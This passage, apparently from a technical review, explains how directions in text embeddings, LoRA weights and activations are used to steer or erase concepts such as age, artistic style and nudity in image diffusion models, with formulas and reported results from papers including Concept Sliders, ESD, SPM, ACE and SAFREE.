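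The learned direction caused far fewer side effects than the raw difference. Much of its advantage over an adjective came from applying it after the early steps, which fix the layout of the picture. When the researchers applied it from the start, its side effects were close to those of an adjective. The direction was also slightly less selective than an adjective, but it offers continuous control. A user can make someone a little older, while the word "old" produces a jump. AdapEdit was the most selective, but it does not offer continuous control by itself, and its results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 rather than SDXL.

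This comparison covers only age, which the researchers chose partly because it is easy to judge. For other attributes, including smiles, hair length and the price of cars, the evidence is mostly example pictures. In these pictures, directions learned with the words "man", "woman" and "person" also worked on "doctor", "firefighter" and "Jane".

The directions are reliable only near the original embedding. When Baumann and colleagues moved gradually from the embedding of a prompt for a car to that of the same prompt for an SUV, the picture changed smoothly. When they moved from a car to a frog, the picture changed little near either end and switched abruptly in between. A direction that adjusts a car may therefore be of little use for turning it into something else.

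Someone also has to choose the attribute in advance and write suitable prompts. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) note this limitation in *ELROND* and search for directions without doing either.

### The pooled vector

SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 also receive a pooled vector, a single CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt. In the transformer models, a small network combines it with the step number and uses the result to scale and shift the activations in every block. Some newer models no longer use the pooled vector.

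*Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the global text embedding matters by setting it to zero. In FLUX schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, this lowered the CLIP score from 30.1 to 29.0 for prompts of 10 tokens, but only from 33.1 to 32.8 for prompts of 77 tokens. In HiDream-Fast, it made no measurable difference at either length, whereas setting the main text embedding to zero lowered the score for long prompts from 32.9 to 16.8.

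The pooled vector can still be used to change the image. Starodubcev and colleagues computed the scale-and-shift signal for "long hair", subtracted the one for "short hair", and added a multiple of the difference during generation. This lengthened the hair, and the same procedure with "modern car" and "old car" changed a car's style. After a similar adjustment towards greater complexity in HiDream, human judges rated the new images as more complex than the originals in 70% of comparisons.

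Steering the pooled vector works even though the model hardly uses that vector in normal operation. Deleting a concept from it would probably have little effect on long prompts, since deleting the entire vector has little effect.

### Prompt Sliders

A direction can also be fed into the text encoder instead of added to its output. Textual inversion (2022) creates a new "word" for something the user wants to draw, such as a particular toy. The user supplies pictures of it, usually three to five, and training adjusts the new word's input vector, with the model's weights fixed, until the model can reconstruct them.

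Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts*, adapted this to attributes whose strength can be varied. They learn a vector S and multiply it by a number α before it enters the encoder. The training target for the noise estimate is

ε_θ(z_t, c) + αη Σ_p [ε_θ(z_t, c₊, p) − ε_θ(z_t, c₋, p)]

where c is the starting concept, such as "person", c₊ and c₋ describe more and less of the attribute, and η sets the overall strength. The sum runs over characteristics p that the edit should preserve, such as race or gender. Training adjusts S so that the model's noise estimate with αS in the prompt matches this target, with α drawn at random between 0 and 3. It takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card. For attributes that are hard to put into words, such as the shape of an eyebrow, pairs of images can replace the descriptions.

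The resulting vector has 768 numbers and takes up about 3 KB, compared with 8,922 KB for the LoRA tested against it. SDXL took 9 seconds to make an image with a prompt slider and 13 with the LoRA. The extra time comes from loading and unloading the LoRA, so merging it permanently into the model would avoid the delay. The average CLIP score over 100 prompts was 30.00 for prompt sliders, 28.52 for LoRA sliders and 28.90 for the unmodified model. These scores support the claim that the vectors add the intended attributes, but they don't measure whether the rest of the image stays the same. At high strengths, a slider for curly hair also changed the person's pose.

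Prompt sliders also work on other models with the same text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, vectors trained on SDXL scored 23.97, compared with 23.93 for vectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself and 21.36 with no slider. Baumann and colleagues transferred their directions from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to aMUSEd, an image generator that doesn't use diffusion. The directions thus depend more on the text encoder than on any particular denoising network.

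To erase a concept, Sridhar and Vasconcelos reverse the sign of the bracketed difference in the target. They also train the vector of the concept's existing word instead of a new one, so that typing "bus" no longer produces a bus. They show this for buses, nudity and Van Gogh's style, but only in example pictures. They report no removal rate and no test on implicit prompts, which are an obvious weakness because a prompt without the edited word doesn't use the edited vector.

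### What the user requests and what the model can draw

All of these edits change the information that reaches the denoising network but leave the network itself unchanged. This matters little for making a face look older, but much more for preventing a model from producing nudity, because the network can still generate it.

Image generators sometimes add concepts that the prompt doesn't ask for. Li and colleagues found that "a man" often produces a man with glasses, partly because many training photographs of men include glasses that their captions don't mention. Because the network has learned this association, it can add glasses when the prompt contains no word for them, which leaves no obvious vector to subtract.

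These learned associations also cause an edit to change other parts of the image. In one example, adding the age direction to the vector for "woman" also changed the sofa and plants in her flat. The edit changed only that vector, but the network drew a room that suited an older woman. Delaying the edit reduced such changes.

A failed text edit may reflect a weakness in the denoising network rather than the lack of a direction in the embedding. Baumann and colleagues could rarely use a text direction to move a man to the right of the picture, because SDXL often fails to follow that instruction in an ordinary prompt.

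Textual inversion is the strongest reason not to equate erasing a word with erasing a concept, because it shows that an unchanged network can generate something specific from a vector that corresponds to no existing word. Changing the vector for "nudity" therefore removes only one of many inputs that could produce the same picture. SAFREE, which projects prompts away from a set of unsafe concepts, covers more of these inputs than an edit to a single word, but it also leaves the network able to generate those concepts.

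## What do LoRA sliders show about directions in a model's weights?

A LoRA changes the denoising network itself, unlike a text edit. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained LoRAs that each control one attribute, such as a person's age or the rust on a car. The user sets the strength α when generating an image, and a negative α is meant to reverse the change. Most of the paper's experiments used SDXL.

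### How a slider learns one attribute

For an age slider, the training goal is to make images of a person more probable the more they look old rather than young:

P*(X | c) ∝ P(X | c) · [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η

Here X is the image, c is "person", c₊ is "old person", c₋ is "young person" and η sets the strength. The network doesn't output these probabilities, but its noise estimate indicates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable for a given prompt. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a difference between two noise estimates:

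ε*(x, c) = ε(x, c) + η[ε(x, c₊) − ε(x, c₋)]

The unmodified model produces all three estimates on the right. Training adjusts only the LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, until the model with the LoRA gives the target estimate for the plain prompt "person".

An age slider trained this way also tended to change people's race. Gandikota and colleagues therefore trained on several pairs of prompts, such as "Asian old person" and "Asian young person", using the summed target that Prompt Sliders later adopted. Race is the same in both prompts of each pair, so most of its effect cancels out, but the method preserves only the attributes listed in the prompts.

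As with Prompt Sliders, pairs of images can replace the prompts. An artist supplies six to eight pairs, A and B, that differ in the attribute. Training adds noise ε to both images and minimises

‖ε₋(x_t^A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x_t^B) − ε‖²

where ε₋ and ε₊ are the model's estimates with the LoRA at negative and positive strength. Reversing the sign roughly reverses the LoRA's effect, so it can't help much with features that A and B share. It has to learn the difference between them. A slider for eye size trained on such pairs enlarged the average eye area 2.75 times. Textual inversion enlarged it only 1.81 times and changed the rest of the picture more.

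### A line in weight space

Gandikota and colleagues describe a slider as a "low-rank parameter direction", meaning a direction in the model's weights. Changing α moves the full list of weights along a straight line, but the activations need not move along one. A layer that originally turned an input z into Wz now gives Wz + αB(Az), and the added term depends on z.

In the simplest case, a LoRA of rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The layer then adds α(a·z)b to its output, so b sets the direction of the change and a·z sets its size. With α = 1, b = (0.8, 0.6) and a = (1, 0), the input (3, 1) shifts the output three units along b. The input (0, 2) doesn't shift it, and (−1, 2) shifts it one unit backwards. A steering vector would shift the output by the same amount for all three inputs. In a LoRA of higher rank, the direction of the change can also vary with the input.

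A slider usually modifies many layers, and each modified layer changes the input to the next. The network also applies nonlinear functions between layers, so doubling the slider's scale α may not double the change in the image. Moving in a straight line through weight space therefore doesn't guarantee that a slider will age a face smoothly. When one does, that is an empirical finding about the trained network.

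### Strength and side effects

Gandikota and colleagues used 2,500 images to compare their age slider with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits the cross-attention layers, and prompt composition, which adds the noise estimate for "old person" during sampling. They also trained one slider without the protected attributes and another without the low-rank limit. In the table, a higher CLIP change means a stronger edit, and a higher LPIPS score means a larger change to the whole picture.

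| Method | CLIP change | LPIPS | Share of images with changed race or gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Prompt composition | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Slider without protected attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Slider without low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Listing the protected attributes did the most to preserve race and gender, while the low-rank limit did more to preserve the rest of the picture. Gandikota and colleagues compared a low-rank change with an unrestricted one but did not try a range of ranks. The result is good evidence that restricting the change helps, but it doesn't show how many dimensions age needs.

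The timing of the edit also contributed to the low LPIPS score. The researchers left the slider off for the first steps and found that switching it on between steps 850 and 750, counting down from 1,000, gave the best balance. They delayed prompt composition in a similar way, so the comparison between the two methods is fairly even. Baumann and colleagues found that the slider, unlike a text direction, can't pick out one person in a scene.

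Removing a concept requires negative slider settings, which gave mixed results. In tests of 15 sliders at 12 strengths, attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, changed about equally in both directions, but attributes such as glasses changed much less at negative settings. This may partly be because many of the portraits had no glasses to remove. Another possible reason is that the slider learns from the model's own response to prompts, and image generators are poor at following prompts such as "without glasses".

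Several sliders can run together because their weight changes add up: W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + … Gandikota and colleagues combined as many as 50, and the example pictures remained coherent, but they did not measure how much that many sliders interfered with each other. Even a single slider can bring in associated features. For example, the "fine dining" slider also made the portions smaller.

Two other sliders improved image quality. Human raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 SDXL images, but in only 22% of the images made from the same prompts and starting noise with a "fix hands" slider. Training this slider used no new pictures of hands, only prompts such as "realistic hands, five fingers" and "poorly drawn hands", so the ability to draw better hands was probably already in the network. A "repair" slider targeted warped objects and other general flaws, and raters judged its images more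 realistic in about 80% of 250 pairs. However, FID, an automated measure of image quality, improved when the researchers moved the repair slider towards more distortion.

### Finding sliders without naming them

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start with a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and let the attributes emerge from the images. They generate about 5,000 images, convert the predicted final image at each step into a CLIP embedding, and apply principal component analysis to the embeddings. For each leading component v, they train one LoRA to minimise

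1 − cos(Δφ, v)

where Δφ is the change that the LoRA causes in the picture's CLIP embedding. Finding 64 sliders took less than two hours on one graphics card. Most of the tests used a fast four-step version of SDXL, but the method also produced working sliders for FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer.

The components are at right angles in CLIP's space, but the sliders may not be at right angles in the generator's weights or activations. CLIP also strongly influences which attributes appear. When the researchers analysed the generator's own predicted images instead of CLIP embeddings, the sliders mostly controlled colour, texture and shape. Sliders for recognisable attributes are therefore partly evidence about CLIP.

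The sliders are still useful for exploring what a model can draw. In 72% of comparisons, users judged sets of images made with three random sliders each to be more diverse than the fast model's ordinary output. Another test compared the results from sliders found for "artwork in the style of a famous artist" with SDXL images in the styles of 4,388 named artists. Ten of these sliders covered that range of styles about as well as 64 Concept Sliders with attributes chosen in advance, and adding more than about 40 brought little further benefit. With a fixed training budget, rank-one LoRAs did better than higher-rank ones.

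The sliders do not necessarily correspond to individual artists, so this method offers no obvious way to remove one painter's style. Some sliders also work on prompts very different from the one used to find them. In example pictures, sliders for age and appearance that the researchers found with the prompt "person" also changed athletes and dogs. The researchers used embeddings from a face recognition model instead of CLIP for those sliders.

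### Rank-one adapters that erase

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, used rank-one adapters to erase concepts. They call each adapter an SPM, for semi-permeable membrane, because it should block one concept and let others through. A layer with an SPM computes

y = Wx + γ(r·x)s

where s is the erasing signal, r determines how strongly each input triggers it, and γ is a gate that depends on the prompt. This is a rank-one LoRA with a gate added. The researchers put one in each linear and convolutional layer of the U-Net, which increased the size of the model by about 0.05%.

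To erase Snoopy, they train the adapter so that the noise estimate for "Snoopy" matches

ε(c₀) − η[ε(c_Snoopy) − ε(c₀)]

where c₀ is a replacement concept, usually the empty prompt. The second term pushes the image beyond the replacement and further away from Snoopy. Another part of the objective, called latent anchoring, penalises changes to other concepts. It samples text embeddings at random, favouring those least similar to "Snoopy", and requires the model's noise estimates for them to stay the same.

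During generation, the gate takes the larger of two scores: the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the erased concept, and the share of the concept's words that appear in the prompt. For a long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46, but the word score is 1, so the adapter runs at full strength. For an implicit prompt, the word score can be zero, so the adapter may run at only partial strength.

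These protections preserved other concepts but also weakened the erasure. Lyu and colleagues tested each one separately on an adapter for Mickey Mouse. The first column gives a CLIP score for how closely the images match Mickey, which is 71.94 for the original model. The other two columns give FID scores comparing images of Snoopy and of a legislator with the original model's, so lower scores mean those concepts changed less.

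| Version | Mickey, CLIP score | Snoopy, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45.68 | 103.50 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 50.33 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 42.25 | 28.34 |
| Anchoring and gate | 63.04 | 31.28 | 10.67 |

Lyu and colleagues use example images to argue that Mickey is already gone at a score of 63.04 and that lower scores mostly reflect changes elsewhere in the picture, such as the background. A test on Snoopy gives some reason for doubt. CLIP still classed about 80% of the SPM's images as Snoopy rather than as the replacement concept, compared with about 22% for ESD, a method that retrains the network's own weights. But ESD changed the images of dogs much more, with an FID of 45.94, while the SPM's was 10.11.

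The adapters can be quite precise. One adapter was trained to erase *The Starry Night*. The similarity between the original and edited models' versions of that painting fell to 0.09, where higher means closer to a copy, while the similarity for Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* remained at 0.84. However, erasing Mickey Mouse also damaged images of Minnie Mouse, and it is unclear whether a user would want that.

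To remove nudity, Lyu and colleagues trained the adapter for five times as long as usual and doubled the gate's strength. NudeNet then detected 85.3% fewer exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. The adapter also worked without retraining on some community models derived from Stable Diffusion, though in one case the figures stayed unclothed until the researchers doubled its strength. They acknowledge that the results fall short of what a safe image service would need.

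Erasing Mickey with adapters of rank one, two, four and eight gave CLIP scores of 63.04, 61.96, 62.70 and 62.01, so higher ranks made little difference. One dimension per layer was evidently enough for this method, but that doesn't mean Mickey is a single direction in the activations, because each layer has its own signal s and adds a different amount of it for each input.

### When fixed vectors can replace a weight change

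A LoRA's effect can vary with every prompt, but that flexibility may be unnecessary. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models improved by reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's images, for example on whether the text in them is readable, and the model's weights change to raise the score. Adding a small set of fixed vectors to the original model reproduced most of the improvement.

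They froze the original model's weights and added a vector to the output of each transformer block. The vectors differ between blocks, between text and image tokens, between the runs with and without the prompt, and between early and late steps. Each vector is the same for every prompt, starting noise, and token of its type. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this makes 188 vectors with about 289,000 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA produced by reinforcement learning.

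These transformers predict a velocity v, the noise minus the clean latent, instead of the noise alone. The researchers added noise to images from the improved model and chose the vectors s to minimise

‖v_s(x_t) − v_RL(x_t)‖²

where v_s is the prediction of the original model with the vectors and v_RL is that of the improved model. The scoring program played no part in this fitting.

Across six image models, the fixed vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the gain in score on tests of readable text, correct combinations of objects, and predicted human preference. On two video models, they recovered 89.8% and 111.9%. Training the vectors directly by reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gave 104.6% of the gain from changing the weights for text and 103.6% for preference.

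Using the average difference between the two models' activations as the vector recovered only 21.5% of the gain for readable text and 12.2% for combinations of objects. Finding the right vectors took more than averaging, so a weak result from an average difference is poor evidence that no effective fixed vector exists.

How can the same vector help a model write "bakery" in one picture and "library" in another? The frozen network does the prompt-specific work, largely through attention. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image tokens attend to text tokens and to each other. If we add the same vector δ to every text key, an image token with query q changes the share m of its attention that goes to text:

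m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ/√d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. Suppose two image tokens each give 20% of their attention to text. If q·δ/√d is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, their shares become about 40% and 8%. In the real network, normalisation can also make the key shift differ between tokens.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by making image tokens read the unsteered model's text keys and values. This left only 20.5% of the vectors' gain for readable text and 10.5% of their gain for preference. It also removed about three quarters of the gains in the models improved by reinforcement learning, so the gains from both methods depend heavily on this route.

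In ordinary cross-attention, by contrast, each image token attends only to text. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a token's attention scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. The vectors can still act in other ways, and Wan2.1, one of the video models in which they worked, uses cross-attention. None of the eight models was a U-Net.

The fixed vectors reproduced side effects of reinforcement learning along with its intended effect. The model trained on human preference kept only 52% of the original model's variety among images for the same prompt, and the original model with the vectors kept the same share.

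Fixed vectors can produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning, but they don't reproduce every weight change this well. Fitted vectors reduced the error by 87% and 69% for the trained LoRAs, but by only 44% and 33% for random LoRAs of comparable effect. A simple change in activations also doesn't have to correspond to a simple change in weights. Reducing the trained LoRAs to rank one kept only 43% of the preference gain and 63% of the text gain, much less than the fixed vectors recovered.

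The vectors did worse when a model had to learn something new. When LoRAs were trained to draw six fictional people, fixed vectors reproduced 68 to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors reproduced 81 to 91%. The vectors captured each person's general appearance but often missed the identity.

Meral and colleagues did not test weight changes that erase a concept. Fixed vectors may suit erasure because the model doesn't have to learn a new subject, but erasure also has to leave images from unrelated prompts unchanged. SPM does this with input-dependent strengths and a gate, while a fixed vector would have to rely on the frozen network.

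## How is a direction used to remove a concept?

Most removal methods combine a direction for the unwanted concept with a rule for changing the network's vectors along that direction. The rules are formulas that work on both activations and text embeddings. In the formulas below, c is the vector to change and s is the concept's direction, scaled to length one. The dot product s·c measures how much of the concept c contains.

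### Subtraction, projection and reflection

Constant subtraction, c − a·s, subtracts the same amount a of the concept direction s from every vector c. If c = (3, 4, 0), s = (1, 0, 0) and a = 1, the result is (2, 4, 0), which still contains two units of the concept.

Projection removes however much of the concept a vector c contains by computing c − (s·c)s, where s is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. In matrix form, this is (I − ssᵀ)c, where I is the identity matrix. For example, if s is (1, 0, 0), projection turns (3, 4, 0) into (0, 4, 0).

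Reflection, (I − 2ssᵀ)c, subtracts twice as much as projection and gives (−3, 4, 0). The vector keeps its length of 5, whereas projection shortens it to 4. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) chose reflection for this reason when they edited cross-attention outputs in *CASteer*. They write both operations as (I − βssᵀ)c, with β = 1 for projection and β = 2 for reflection. Length can matter if a later layer rescales its input to a standard size, because rescaling a projected vector would magnify everything that remains. With reflection, however, it's hard to predict how a Snoopy component of −3 will affect the picture.

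Reflection also goes wrong when a vector already points away from the concept. It turns (−3, 4, 0) into (3, 4, 0), so it adds the concept to a part of the picture that didn't have it. Clipping prevents this by changing a vector only when s·c is positive:

c′ = c − β · max(s·c, 0) · s

The table shows what each operation does to both vectors and to a third, (0.5, 0.87, 0). The third vector represents a concept we want to keep and is at 60 degrees to s.

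| Operation | (3, 4, 0) | (−3, 4, 0) | Kept concept (0.5, 0.87, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, a = 1 | (2, 4, 0) | (−4, 4, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) |
| Projection | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0.87, 0) |
| Reflection | (−3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) |
| Clipped projection | (0, 4, 0) | (−3, 4, 0) | (0, 0.87, 0) |
| Clipped reflection | (−3, 4, 0) | (−3, 4, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) |

The problem also occurs in practice. When Gaintseva and colleagues raised β to 3 in one image generator, nudity increased again if they didn't use clipping, but not if they did.

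Clipping doesn't protect the kept concept, because its dot product with s is positive. If a kept concept is at an angle θ to s, projection leaves sin²θ of its original strength and reflection leaves 1 − 2cos²θ. At 60 degrees, that is 75% after projection and 50% after reflection. At 45 degrees, projection leaves half and reflection leaves nothing.

Clipping also makes an edit harder to build into the model. If a layer ends by multiplying its input by a matrix W, engineers can build in an unclipped edit by replacing W with (I − βssᵀ)W, which adds no time to generation. A clipped edit depends on the sign of s·c, which varies with the input, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

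### Removing several directions at once

If a concept occupies several directions, we can make them the columns of a matrix C and project out the subspace they span:

c′ = (I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ)c

The factor (CᵀC)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. Removing overlapping directions one after another doesn't work as well, because removing the second can reintroduce a component along the first. For example, projecting (1, 0, 0) out of c = (3, 4, 0) gives (0, 4, 0), and then projecting out (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (−1.92, 1.44, 0), which has a component of −1.92 along the first direction. The subspace formula gives (0, 0, 0), because c lies in the plane that the two directions span. Here it removes the concept completely, but also everything else in c.

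*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to prompt embeddings, using the embeddings of phrases for the unwanted concept as the columns of C. It then projects the result into the space spanned by averages of the prompt's own token vectors, so that it still resembles an ordinary prompt. This second projection can bring back a little of the concept, because the two spaces are generally not at right angles. *SAFREE* changes only the tokens it identifies as unsafe, while *InGuard* (2026) blends the original and projected embeddings in proportions that vary by token.

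*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) applies the same kind of projection to the value vectors in cross-attention. It does not give a rigorous theory of how these edits accumulate from layer to layer, leaving that to future work.

### Estimating the direction

All of these formulas remove whatever s represents, so a poor estimate of s can undermine any of them. The simplest estimator, called the difference of means, is the average difference between examples with and without the concept. Haas and colleagues used it in h-space. Gaintseva and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "junco" (a small bird) and "junco, with Snoopy", with the same random seed for both prompts. They compute a separate direction for each layer and step, using 50 pairs for a character and 210 for nudity. Anything that regularly accompanies the concept stays in the direction, as with glasses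 and age in h-space.

Projecting out the difference of means makes the two averages equal. In the earlier example on a sheet of paper, the smiling face was at (3, 1) and the neutral face at (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). Projecting out that direction moves the smiling face onto the neutral one. LEACE, a linear concept erasure method, also makes the averages equal, but changes the activations as little as possible.

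A second option is to use the weights of a linear probe. These give the best direction for detecting the concept, which can differ from the direction that separates the averages. Suppose the averages differ by one unit on each of two independent activations, but the second activation has four times the variance. The best linear probe gives the second a quarter of the weight, so its direction is (1, 0.25) rather than (1, 1). Projecting out (1, 0.25) leaves a difference of about (−0.18, 0.71) between the averages, which a new probe could still detect.

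Principal components can be computed without labels, but they are the directions in which the data vary most, which may have little to do with the unwanted concept. They are more useful when computed from difference vectors, and can then serve as the columns of C.

The fourth option is to learn s by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's output changes in the desired way. This takes into account how later layers respond. Meral and colleagues used learned vectors to reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning, but average differences reproduced much less of it. However, even if a vector steers well, projecting it out may not remove the concept.

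### Negative guidance

The same arithmetic works on the network's noise estimates. The program doesn't need a stored direction for this, because it can compute one at each step by running the network on a description of the unwanted concept. Ordinary generation already exaggerates the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance. The simplest way to avoid a concept u is to use it as a negative prompt, replacing the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

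ε(z, u) + g[ε(z, p) − ε(z, u)]

where z is the noisy latent, p is the user's prompt and g is the guidance scale. This pushes the image away from u at every step, even if the user's prompt has nothing to do with u.

In Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues keep the empty prompt and subtract a separate safety term:

ε(z) + g[ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], with γ = μ[ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

The factor μ takes a separate value for each number in the latent. It is zero where the difference ε(z, p) − ε(z, u) is at or above a threshold. Below the threshold, μ grows with the size of the difference, up to a maximum of 1. The threshold has a similar purpose to clipping, since it limits the edit to the parts of the latent where the prompt appears to lead towards the unwanted concept.

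The program can also preserve the layout of the picture by waiting several steps before applying the safety term. The delay is 15 steps in the weakest of the four settings and zero in the strongest. A momentum term strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing the same way.

Schramowski and colleagues describe u with a list of 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". On the I2P prompts, the share of images that detectors classed as inappropriate fell from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at four increasingly strong settings. A plain negative prompt reduced the share to 18%, about the same as the second setting, so at that strength the main advantage of Safe Latent Diffusion is a smaller change to the picture. The detectors' false alarm rate was also about 9%, so many of the images still flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless.

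Another test used prompts that named a country followed by the word "body". Without safety guidance, 35% of the images across 50 countries showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. With guidance, these figures fell to about 9% and 12%. Countries that had more nude images without guidance still tended to have more with it, so guidance weakened the learned association without eliminating it.

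*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to the velocity predictions of FLUX.1. At each step, the method subtracts the velocity for the unwanted concept from the velocity for a safe replacement. Adding this difference to every image would also alter unrelated pictures, so the method applies a correction only when the velocity for the user's prompt points far enough towards the unwanted concept. With a threshold of zero and a strength of 1, the formula is a clipped projection. The paper uses a strength of 3, which goes further than reflection, and a threshold that leaves weak matches unchanged. Computing the difference takes two extra network runs per step for each concept, unless the program uses averages stored in advance.

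### Training the guidance into the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the safety guidance, because it is part of the sampling program. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, therefore trained its effect into the network. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), aims to make an image less probable the more it looks like the concept u:

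P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(u | x)^η

Using the same derivation as for Concept Sliders, they turn this into a target for the network's noise estimate when the prompt is u:

ε(z) − η[ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

Suppose one number in the estimate is 2 with an empty prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh". The concept raises the number by 3, so with η = 1 the target is 3 below the empty-prompt value, at −1. The target is the "Van Gogh" estimate reflected around the empty-prompt estimate. A frozen copy of the model supplies both estimates, and a second copy learns to match the target in 1,000 small updates. Training needs only images that the model generates itself.

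The effect depends on which layers are trained. Cross-attention layers respond to the words of the prompt, so training only these removes Van Gogh's style mainly when a prompt names him. Training the other layers also removes features of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. This is a drawback when removing a style, but it helps when removing nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

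To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues trained the layers outside cross-attention, which reduced the number of images with exposed body parts generated from I2P prompts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data, produced 417 such images. Raising η from 1 to 3 and then 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 88% and then 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 14% and then 34%.

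In a study of artistic styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by a particular artist. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21, and real works by a different artist with a similar style 3.16. ESD lowered the imitations' average to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts. ESD's images therefore looked less like the artist's work than the similar artist's did, which is consistent with a training target that pushes images beyond neutral.

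Whole objects were harder to erase. When the researchers erased ten object classes one at a time, a classifier's average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to erase, and accuracy on them fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%.

One likely reason for the side effects is that the training target moves the model away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb other concepts. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) argues that negative guidance is a poor training target because several methods that use it have difficulty reducing nudity beyond a certain point. Researchers still use the approach, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes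 a version for models that predict velocities.

The ESD paper also claims that users can't get around the edit even if they have the weights. That claim was too strong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) reviews attacks that bring erased concepts back.

### Protecting other concepts with a null space

ESD's training objective has no term that protects other concepts. Closed-form editing includes one, and it finds the new weights with a single matrix calculation instead of gradual training. It edits the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer. For each such matrix W, the editor looks for a change Δ that minimises

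‖(W + Δ)T₁ − WS‖² + ‖ΔT₀‖²

The columns of T₁ are vectors for unwanted text, S contains safe replacements, and T₀ contains text to preserve. The first term makes the unwanted text act like its replacement, and the second reduces the damage to everything else. The result is a compromise between the two, and the damage accumulates as more concepts are erased.

*ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes the protection a strict condition. It replaces Δ with ΔP, where P is a projection that keeps only the directions at right angles to every vector in T₀ (its null space). Because PT₀ = 0, the edited matrix gives exactly the same output as before for all the preserved text, that is, (W + ΔP)T₀ = WT₀. A further step adjusts the safe replacements, because unsafe and preserved text can still interact when attention combines them with image features.

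In the 60-degree example, we protect (0.5, 0.87, 0) by measuring the unwanted concept with r = (1, −0.58, 0) instead of s. The dot product of r with s is 1, and with the kept concept it is 0, so the edit c − (r·c)s removes s completely and leaves the kept concept unchanged. But for c = (3, 4, 0), the measured amount falls from 3 to 0.69, so the edit leaves 2.31 units along s. If the preserved text spans every dimension, P is zero and the edit can't remove anything.

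Wang and colleagues tested the method, ACE, by erasing 1,000 concepts from Stable Diffusion. The share of images generated from I2P prompts that contained nudity fell from 14% to 2%, the same as with UCE, an earlier closed-form method. FID on everyday captions (lower is better) rose from 14.37 to 47.36 with ACE and to 69.17 with UCE. In a separate test on objects related to the erased ones, a classifier recognised the object in 88.2% of images from the original model, 53.0% after ACE and 3.5% after UCE.

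These are large improvements over UCE, but the FID score contradicts the paper's claim that the images are indistinguishable from the original model's. ACE changes only the key and value matrices, so the images would have been identical if it had protected every caption exactly. Either many of the captions were outside the preserved set, or the protection was only approximate.

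## How well does projecting the prompt away from unsafe concepts work?

Projection is easiest to apply to the prompt, because the program can edit the text embedding without changing the denoising network. Yoon and colleagues' SAFREE does this with the subspace formula described above, and later papers often use it as a baseline. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 3.4%. On four harder sets of prompts, 11.4% to 58.5% still produced nudity, depending on the set.

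### Finding the trigger words

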